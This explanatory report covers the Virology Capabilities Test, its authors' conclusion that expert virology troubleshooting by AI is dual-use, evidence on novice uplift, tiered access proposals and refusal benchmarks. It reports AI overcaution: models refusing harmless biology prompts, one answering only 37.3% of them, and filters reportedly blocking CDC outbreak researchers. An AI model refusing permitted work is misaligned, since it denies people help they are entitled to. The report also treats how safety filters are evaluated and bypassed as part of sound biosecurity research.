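# What the authors of the Virology Capabilities Test concluded about biosecurity and AI policy

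## What the test found and what its authors recommended

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions, many with images, about diagnosing and fixing problems in practical virology work. Researchers use it to measure how much an AI model can help someone who works with viruses in a laboratory. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and eight coauthors reported that the best publicly available models answered these questions better than expert virologists did. They concluded that help of this quality is a dual-use technology, because it serves beneficial research but can also serve people who want to cause harm. They therefore recommended that AI companies not offer it to everyone.

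Long before AI, work on vaccines and antiviral drugs relied on many of the methods a person would need to misuse a virus, and those methods are hard to learn. Papers and textbooks cover only part of what a working virologist knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice or from colleagues and rarely write down. Seth Donoughe, a coauthor, told TIME magazine that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make bioweapons failed (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*).

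Earlier tests had shown that AI models were strong on theory. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers the concepts behind such weapons. OpenAI's model o1 scored around 87% on it, compared with 60% for human experts, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers. It was much less clear whether models could also help with practical lab work. The VCT's makers examined that question by testing troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change.

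Götting is a virologist by training. He wrote his doctorate at Hannover Medical School on the sequencing, evolution and transmission of DNA viruses, according to a biography from the Foresight Institute, and then worked on air disinfection and genetic sequencing as defences against pandemics. In spring 2024 he joined SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, to co-lead the VCT. He has since succeeded Donoughe, a former research biologist, as director of its AI group. Donoughe explained the handover in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Hendrycks, another coauthor, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The rest of the team came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC.

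### How the test works

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives the fullest description of how the team made the questions. The team recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six), many of them at a meeting of the American Society for Virology. The virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Finally, people without virology expertise tried to answer the questions using web search, and the team removed any they could solve. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio counts 68 contributors before this filtering, while Hendrycks and Hiscott report 57 virologists; the lower figure may cover only those whose questions were kept.

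The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. The team left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

Donoughe told TIME that a question usually describes a researcher who has been growing a certain virus in certain cells, under certain conditions, for a certain time, and something has gone wrong. The test-taker has to identify the most likely problem. An invented question about baking could take the same form. A baker has been feeding a sourdough starter with flour and water for five days in a cool room, and it bubbled strongly on the second day but has been flat ever since. The test-taker would then have to pick the correct statements from a list.

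- The early bubbles probably came from bacteria and not from yeast.
- The starter is dead, and the baker should throw it out.
- A slightly warmer spot would probably help.
- A spoonful of salt would set it going again.

An experienced baker would pick the statements about bacteria and about warmth. Picking only one would earn no credit, because the VCT's multiple-response format requires the exact set of correct statements. The answers to the real questions are much harder to look up.

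The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 279-question version of the test, puts the number of statements at four to ten per question. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so under this scoring rule someone who ticks at random will be right about 6% of the time on the shortest questions and about 0.1% on the longest. A score of 22% on the VCT therefore takes real knowledge, though it would be worse than guessing on an ordinary exam with four options.

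To get a human baseline, the team asked virologists to name their specialties and gave each one questions in those areas, excluding any they had written or reviewed. The experts could use the internet. The team could then compare a model with each expert on the questions that expert had answered.

### The scores in 2025 and now

In 2025, the experts averaged 22.1% on questions tailored to each of them, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It is fairer to compare scores on the same questions, and on that measure o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outscored 81% of them. The first model to outscore the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published the finding.

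The experts did badly even in their own fields, where they had to match answers that a few virologists had agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual specialists are worse than expected at matching that consensus, whereas models, which have learned from the whole field's writing, are surprisingly good at it. Some of the agreed answers may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few consistent cases in which models disagreed with the experts' answer, and wondered how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable yardstick. A few wrong answers could hardly explain such a large gap between models and experts, but the result is still better evidence that models are useful to consult than that they are better virologists.

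The VCT also measures only single-turn conversations, with one question and one answer, as SecureBio researcher Bryce Cai pointed out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Someone working in a lab would ask follow-up questions and share new pictures, and could misread the advice or carry it out badly.

Newer models have since surpassed the 2025 scores. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives that newer OpenAI model a score of about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. The chart's line for human experts is at 21.6%.

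GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio built to be more resistant to shortcuts, such as giveaways in the wording, that let a model find the right statements without knowing the virology. If the model had owed much of its original score to shortcuts, it should have done noticeably worse on the new version, and it did not. This is one model on two related tests, but the result removes an obvious reason to doubt the high scores.

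SecureBio measured the 61% score with OpenAI's biological classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous biology, switched off, so it does not show what a member of the public gets from the model. SecureBio also reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out every question the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and gets 42 of the other 70 right, its corrected score is 60%, though it has given useful help on only 42 questions. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters because it wants to know what a model could do if someone got past the safeguards. The corrected score measures that capability and does not show how well the safeguards work.

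*Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states that the Forum supported the VCT's development through its AI Safety Fund. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several of these developers, as Mueller and Donoughe (2026) noted in *2025 in Review*. The organisation that wrote the test therefore also runs it and earns money from it. However, regulators, company safety teams and academic researchers can obtain the questions, so they can check SecureBio's scores themselves.

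### The conclusion and the recommendations

The authors' central conclusion is that a model's ability to troubleshoot highly dual-use methods as well as an expert "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology", as the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* quotes the paper. The claim is about this ability rather than any particular piece of information, and it applies only when the help reaches expert level and the methods are highly dual-use. A model that explains how vaccines work or helps a student fix a routine experiment does not fall under it.

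The VCT directly tests only the first condition. Its questions cover standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and they leave out the most hazardous material. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that a model that troubleshoots ordinary methods well will do the same for the worrying ones. SecureBio states that the ability applies equally to both, and later results give this some support. SecureBio modelled the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on the VCT but restricted it to pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. It measured 64.7% for GPT-5.5 on this test, again above every expert who took it. The scores alone cannot show whether such help would let more people do harm.

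Several people and organisations made recommendations based on the conclusion, and readers can easily credit all nine authors with what only one of them said. Chow's article in TIME quotes Donoughe and Hendrycks but not Götting. It also quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who did not co-write the paper. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote their commentary in their own names.

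| Who | Where | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The authors together | Their paper, in the summary by the Center for AI Safety | Keep highly dual-use virology capabilities out of public systems. Use know-your-customer checks, which verify who a user is and for whom they work, to give access to researchers at institutions with appropriate safety protocols. |
| The VCT team | Its announcement of the test | Assess models more rigorously before launch. Put strong biosecurity safeguards into the next generation. Give models without safeguards only to researchers at institutions that meet biosafety standards. |
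| SecureBio | Its own account of the test, by SecureBio | Add oversight but keep access open for legitimate researchers. Public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most conducive to mass harm. |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | AI Frontiers | Filter models by default and lift the filters for vetted researchers. Screen for dangerous pathogens at remote-controlled laboratories. Do not make expert-level virology agents easily available to unvetted people. |
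| Donoughe | TIME, quoted by Chow | Be cautious about how these capabilities are distributed. |
| Hendrycks | TIME, quoted by Chow | Give only trusted third parties the unfiltered models. Have good safeguards in place within six months. |
| Inglesby (not an author) | TIME, quoted by Chow | Do not rely on industry self-regulation. Require an evaluation of every new model before release. |

None of the proposals in the table would stop virologists from using AI. They would all withhold the most dangerous help from the general public and offer it to people who pass some kind of check, but they differ on how much to withhold. SecureBio's example is detailed protocols for growing organisms that require biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest grades of laboratory containment. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of detailed instructions for manipulating pathogens on the US select agents list,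 the government's register of specially controlled pathogens and toxins. A public model could comply with either rule and still answer much of the VCT, because of what the test leaves out. The Center for AI Safety's summary refers to "highly dual-use virology capabilities", which could cover much more. A company that wanted to follow this advice would have to decide for itself which capabilities to withhold, because a high VCT score does not identify them.

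The proposed checks on users also vary. In the summary of the paper and the team's announcement, access depends on the researcher's institution and its safety standards. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a looser check, in which a researcher contacts the provider's sales staff and shows that the work is beneficial. Speaking to TIME, Hendrycks contrasted a researcher in MIT's biology department with "random people who made an account a second ago", a comparison that doesn't cover users who fall between the two.

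The dates explain the call for earlier assessment. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had overtaken the median expert in February 2024, the public had access to that capability for about 14 months before the authors reported it. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that safeguards take months to build because a developer has to define what a model should refuse, assemble training examples, test the filters and install them across all its products. They therefore want companies to begin before a model scores high on a test like the VCT. Hendrycks told TIME that it would be "reckless" for companies to still lack good safeguards six months later, in October 2025.

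Two of the proposals in AI Frontiers concern cloud laboratories and AI agents rather than chatbots. Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, so a person could have work done there without the skill or equipment to do it. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest measures such as screening orders for known hazardous genetic sequences. AI agents could remove another obstacle by carrying out steps themselves instead of giving instructions that the user must interpret and follow. The VCT doesn't test cloud laboratories or AI agents, so the case for both proposals rests on the two writers' view of how a misuse attempt would unfold.

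Hendrycks and Inglesby disagree about who should enforce these measures. Hendrycks said industry self-regulation was technologically feasible, though he acknowledged that some companies might delay. Inglesby wanted lawmakers to step in, arguing that the most conscientious companies spend time and money on safety work that their competitors can skip. In its announcement, the VCT team called for more rigorous assessment before launch but did not call for a law to require it.

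## Whether expert-level advice lets more people cause harm

Troubleshooting help is a security problem only if it lets someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. The argument that it does starts with Donoughe's point that past attempts failed partly because people lacked expertise. AI models now offer expertise to anyone who opens an account, so more people could succeed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott made the boldest version of this argument in AI Frontiers. They wrote that the risk depends on how many people have the skills to make a weapon, whether any of them intend to, and how severe the harm would be. By their count, only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skills so far, and none has been inclined to start a pandemic. If models make those skills available to hundreds of millions of people, they argued, the probability of a deliberate release grows "by orders of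 magnitude". They accepted that no freely available model could yet create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise, but thought the risk would rise well before one could.

The Virology Capabilities Test paper moves quickly from who can get expert-level advice to who has the skill to use it. Hundreds of millions of people can ask a model for advice, but only an unknown fraction of them could use the answer to do something they couldn't do before.

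### How many people the advice would have to help

The proportional increase in capable people depends on that fraction and on how many people are capable already. As a purely illustrative example, suppose a model has 300 million users. If 300 people in the world already have the skills, the advice would double that number by making one user in a million capable. If 30,000 people already have them, it would have to make one user in 10,000 capable to double the number.

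The starting number is in dispute. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that about 89,000 people could already engineer a virus, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. The table adds that estimate and shows what a hundredfold increase would take, since "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100.

| People already capable | Share of users the advice must make capable to double the pool | Share needed to multiply the pool by 100 |
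|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 89,000 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 34 |

Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim is easy to believe if only a few hundred people could engineer a virus to begin with. But if 89,000 already could, a model would have to enable one in 34 of its users to do so, and nobody has shown anything close to that.

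The calculation also measures risk by capability alone. A capable person still needs equipment and materials, has to persist through repeated failures, and has to want to cause harm. If newly capable people are less likely to try than those who were already capable, the risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people.

Righetti's model allows for this. It covers attacks by individuals or very small groups and compares the present with a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a dangerous virus and also helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to make such a virus grows elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack grows about sevenfold, from 0.15% to roughly 1.0%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers have only a first degree, and Righetti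 assumed that biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training are five to ten times as likely to try.

These are judgements about an event with almost no precedent, and the higher figure ranges from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. A sevenfold rise is well short of "orders of magnitude", but on Righetti's figures it would still mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, so a person could reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's arithmetic and still want controls. However, the scenario is hypothetical. Righetti defined it as a threshold that future systems might cross, and proposed a randomised trial to test whether they had.

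### What novices achieved with models

Two experiments have tested whether models help beginners, one at a computer and one in a laboratory, and their results look contradictory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the computer-based study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, including Götting and Donoughe, ran it for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science worked through the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. They alternated between tasks where they could use several leading models and tasks where they had only the internet.

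These novices scored 27.7% on the VCT with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists working without AI scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, compared with 31.0% for experts. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, and models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and the groups with and without models did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because a large part of a model's contribution is finding the right literature, which these participants already had.

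Ten people is a very small sample, and the VCT figures depend heavily on how those ten happened to use the models. The test also excludes questions that a web search can answer, so people limited to the web are almost certain to do badly. The fivefold difference therefore exaggerates how much better a model is than the internet for ordinary laboratory questions.

The novices also did worse than the models they were consulting, scoring 16 points below o3 on the VCT even though o3 was one of the models they could use. People who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes discard the good one, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

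Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory experiment, which is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core workflow was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came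 from.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core workflow. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial can rule out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on complete beginners, but not a moderate one.

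The results on individual steps suggest a moderate effect. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the workflow, so it deserves less weight than a comparison planned in advance, but it uses far more of the laboratory data.

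Both results can be right because the experiments tested different things. Someone answering a VCT question is given the relevant facts and has to make a judgement. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice those facts, describe them to the model, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

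Participants failed partly because of poor technique and partly because the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, which begins with planning done entirely on a computer. They found that only 29 people in the model group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original records had suggested that 56 people planned correctly, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but the notebooks showed that many of the 56 went on to use the wrong materials or the wrong method.

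That figure may overstate the novices' practical skill, since people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Even so, it shifts much of the blame from the users to the models. It also shows that a VCT score is a weak guide to related skills. The same generation of models that outscored most virologists on the VCT made consequential mistakes in planning a standard piece of molecular biology, which the VCT doesn't cover.

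Better models could change the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. VCT scores have also risen since the trial began. In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), Righetti, also a coauthor of the trial, noted that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti recommended a new laboratory trial about every six months, but warned that such trials may understate what models can do because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models.

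No completed laboratory trial of late-2026 models appears to be public. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the nearest substitute, a November 2026 exercise in which the AI developer Reflection asked 20 novices to write a hypothetical plan. Ten used its Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help. But the exercise had no group limited to the internet, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped beyond what novices could do with the internet alone. It could only compare the two models. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

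Only forecasts are available until such trials have results. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the Active Site results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of people with models would finish the core workflow, compared with 12% of people without them. Virologists overestimated the most. After seeing the results, respondents expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

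Parry and colleagues also asked respondents about a much larger effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median respondent would put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident, at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. So even among people who take the trial seriously as a warning sign, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only slightly more than double their estimate of the risk.

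### Whether hands-on skill is a real barrier

Sceptics can accept every VCT score and still deny that the paper's conclusion follows. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed how eight AI companies test for biological risk, found that models quickly reach the top of the published benchmarks. It was unsure what this implies, because even tests designed around practical laboratory skills nearly always miss many complexities of real work. Turner (2026), a University of Virginia data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, shared this concern. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* reviews the whole field, focusing on the gap between what these evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

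A high VCT score is far from showing that more people could cause harm. The score would have to mean good advice on the problems a particular person runs into, the advice would have to change what that person can do, and the person would have to get through every other stage of an attack. The VCT measures only the quality of advice on one kind of problem, so the other steps are assumptions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 paper, called for policy to aim at precise accounts of how AI would add to physical harm, and at controlled tests in realistic conditions. OpenAI described a similar gap in scientific benchmarks in November 2026, when it introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. It noted that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which existing benchmarks may miss.

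The sceptics' other main argument is that some skills cannot be learned from text. A model can describe good technique, but the user still has to learn it through practice. Other know-how is spread across the members of a team, which a person working alone with a chatbot doesn't have. Active Site's trial gives this view some support. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and eight weeks of almost daily practice, and 94% of them still failed to complete the core workflow. Someone planning an attack would have to arrange the laboratory, materials and practice in secret.

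SecureBio responded in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argued that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimated that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Only diagnosing failures that no document covers takes years, by their estimate, and they thought a dangerous outcome often does not require such expert judgement. As evidence that ordinary competence is widespread, they cited the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

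Most of those students had teachers, which an attacker might not have. But one result from Active Site's trial supports Jia and colleagues' claim quite strongly. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group managed it within eight weeks, with no mentor and no AI. The other two core tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial supports the claim for some basic skills but not for the whole sequence.

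Automation may eventually make the question less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) described AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill. Turner noted, however, that people still built and stocked the laboratory and repaired its equipment, and that its creators did not measure how much it would help a novice.

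SecureBio's reply poses a problem for the argument behind the VCT. Diagnosing unfamiliar failures is the skill that takes years to learn and the one closest to what the VCT was built to test. If the simplest route to harm doesn't require that skill, a model that supplies it removes an obstacle many attackers would never meet. The reply also affects the earlier calculation. If basic skills are common and usually sufficient, the number of people already capable is probably much nearer to 89,000 than to a few hundred, and advice has to help a far larger share of users before it multiplies the risk. The world without chatbots would then be more dangerous than Hendrycks and Hiscott supposed, and chatbots would add less to the danger.

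The two positions can be partly reconciled. A model that handles rare problems well is probably good at common ones too, and it could shorten the weeks or months a beginner needs to learn to recognise common problems. In that case, much of the danger would come from routine help with well-documented methods. A rule that withheld only expert-level troubleshooting would leave most of that help available.

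Expert troubleshooting would matter most to people who already have some training, such as a biology graduate who can carry out a protocol but gets stuck when it fails. They could describe the problem properly, spot a bad answer and act on a good one. Neither experiment tested people like this. METR's post called for work to begin now on trials with experts. These are harder to run than trials with novices because suitable people are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

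## Whether access can be divided between researchers and the public

The Virology Capabilities Test calls for companies to keep dangerous help from the public without taking it away from virologists. To do this, a company must tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and people with a good reason to ask from everyone else.

Companies often can't tell from the wording of a request who is asking or why. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025), a researcher at ETH Zurich, gave the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone with bad intentions might want it too, and both can claim in the chat to be designing a vaccine. Wybitul therefore proposed that companies rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, a university affiliation or a government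 certificate.

Tiered access gives the public a restricted model and vetted users a less restricted one. It works in five steps.

1. The developer and outside experts define which topics to restrict.
2. The developer filters those topics for everyone by default. A classifier reads requests and answers, and blocks the exchange or passes it to a weaker model.
3. A researcher who needs the restricted material applies, and the developer verifies who the applicant is, where they work and what the work is for.
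4. The developer lifts the filter for that user or institution, usually on some topics and not on others.
5. The developer monitors what they do with the model and withdraws access if they misuse it.

Wybitul estimated that a one-off identity check costs less than two dollars per user. Stricter checks, such as asking for a certificate to handle dangerous pathogens, would apply only to the riskiest topics. Wybitul proposed this design but did not test it. It depends on first defining the restricted topics, because the filter can't be more precise than that definition.

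### Where Götting and colleagues drew the line

The 2025 summary of the VCT paper called for companies to withhold "highly dual-use virology capabilities" but did not list them. Götting and Donoughe helped supply a list in July 2026 as joint senior authors of *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures what models refuse. *BioTIER* divides biology into three tiers.

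| Tier | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test whether the safeguards work |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Methods that scientists need but others could misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
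| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, plus harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the history of weapons treaties | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the first tier from a model's training data, so that the model can output less of it if its filters fail.

One of their harmless prompts comes from a researcher who can't recover any DNA at the end of a standard experiment, although the starting material looked fine. The researcher has already tried a few changes and wants to know what is missing. This is a troubleshooting question like those in the VCT, but the experiment is harmless, so the question belongs to the third tier and a model should help anyone who asks it. If the same researcher were stuck on a general method for engineering viruses, the question would move to the second tier. The public model should decline to answer it, but a verified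 virologist should get an answer. If the researcher asked how to evade a DNA supplier's checks, the model should refuse both the public and verified virologists.

BioTIER is stricter with scientists than the VCT team was in 2025. The team wanted researchers at institutions that met biosafety standards to have models without safeguards, but BioTIER would deny first-tier answers to almost all of these researchers. BioTIER is also more specific about what the public should still have access to, and names subjects that a company should never refuse to discuss.

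The tiers depend on a question's subject, not its difficulty, so a beginner's question about engineering viruses is as restricted as an expert's. The scheme therefore restricts routine help that a rule about expert-level troubleshooting would miss. A public model following the scheme would probably decline many questions like those in the VCT.

### How well models keep to it

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. A model for the general public should refuse the 249 prompts in the first tier and the 149 in the second, and answer the 144 in the third. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers, and used three of those models to judge whether each response contained what the user had asked for.

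The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless prompts, refusing about 34. Most models answered more than 98% of them.

Marshall and colleagues deliberately took 60 of the harmless prompts from subjects close to dangerous ones, such as biosafety, epidemiology and textbook virology, and most of the strict models' 34 mistaken refusals were on these prompts. A cell biology student would probably be refused less often than the 76.3% suggests, and someone who teaches biosafety more often.

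The refusal score is hard to interpret because it combines two tiers. A model that refused everything in the first tier and answered everything in the second would score about 63%. Its developer might have decided that the second tier was safe for the public, so a middling score can come from a deliberate policy as well as from weak filters. The score also counts a wrong answer the same as an accurate one. Since Marshall and colleagues used single prompts and did not try to trick the models, a high score doesn't show that a model would keep refusing a determined user.

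The philanthropic funders Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving paid for the work, and several AI firms helped cover development costs. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no part in choosing the topics, writing the prompts or analysing the results, and did not review the manuscript before submission. But AI firms still have an interest in where the line between researcher and public access falls. The prompts are available only on request, so few outsiders can judge whether SecureBio put each one in the right tier.

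Safeguards also change after a model's release. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous prompts to 73.5%. Two other companies' models fell by 15 and 12 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. In the first run the Gemini model itself wrote its refusals, but by July a separate filter accounted for almost all of them, so Google had probably added or tightened one. Gemini still answered nearly every harmless prompt, which is good evidence that a developer can make a model refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones.

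Over-refusal became a bigger problem after the summer. In July, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called it a minority failure and reported that the worst model answered about 75% of harmless prompts, which are questions SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. On 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3%. A week later it still answered only 56.7%, and it continued to refuse almost 99% of the dangerous prompts, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Anthropic had evidently made its filter more precise without making it noticeably weaker.

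### Who gets access now

BioTIER tests the access that the public gets. Whether verified scientists get more depends on the companies' access schemes. OpenAI's terms are a good example of what a know-your-customer check involves.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organisations that want to use the company's main models for biology. Applicants must prove who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work, data analysis and supervised teaching.

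The contract also calls for safeguards after approval, including channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by the organisation's own staff, and a named person to oversee access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend the service without a refund, and most customers must cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the terms.

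This leaves customers to do much of the policing. A large drug company already has staff to do this, but a small laboratory may not, and a scientist who works alone has no organisation to apply through.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. The models these institutions use may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weapons. This is close to BioTIER's division between its second and first tiers.

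OpenAI also reserves a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted users. Its first customers at launch in April 2026 included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. To qualify, organisations had to work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security. OpenAI has since extended access to selected US government and allied partners, and it sponsors access for developers who build defences against biological threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an international coalition for vaccine development, among the users. The biodefence programme is open to qualified applicants from any country.

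Anthropic started with a much blunter division, releasing Claude Fable 5 with a filter that caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. An update in August reduced these handovers by about 85%, and users could then ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain biology for a class. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

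Anthropic was also offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists with these subscriptions would get only Opus-class models while the company worked with the US government on a way to give life scientists more access. Anthropic also said that projects under its rare disease grants might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to trigger the biology filters, on conditions given in its *Rare disease research grants*.

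By November 2026, life scientists could apply for looser biology safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use. Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, is the same underlying model and differs only in its safeguards. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

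### The cost to legitimate research

These filters most hinder people whose beneficial work looks dangerous. Claude's restrictions reportedly blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions the incident in one sentence and doesn't identify the model, the request or the length of any delay. No other account appears to confirm it. The incident is plausible, given how much biology Anthropic blocked when it launched Fable 5, but there is no evidence that it slowed the response to the outbreak.

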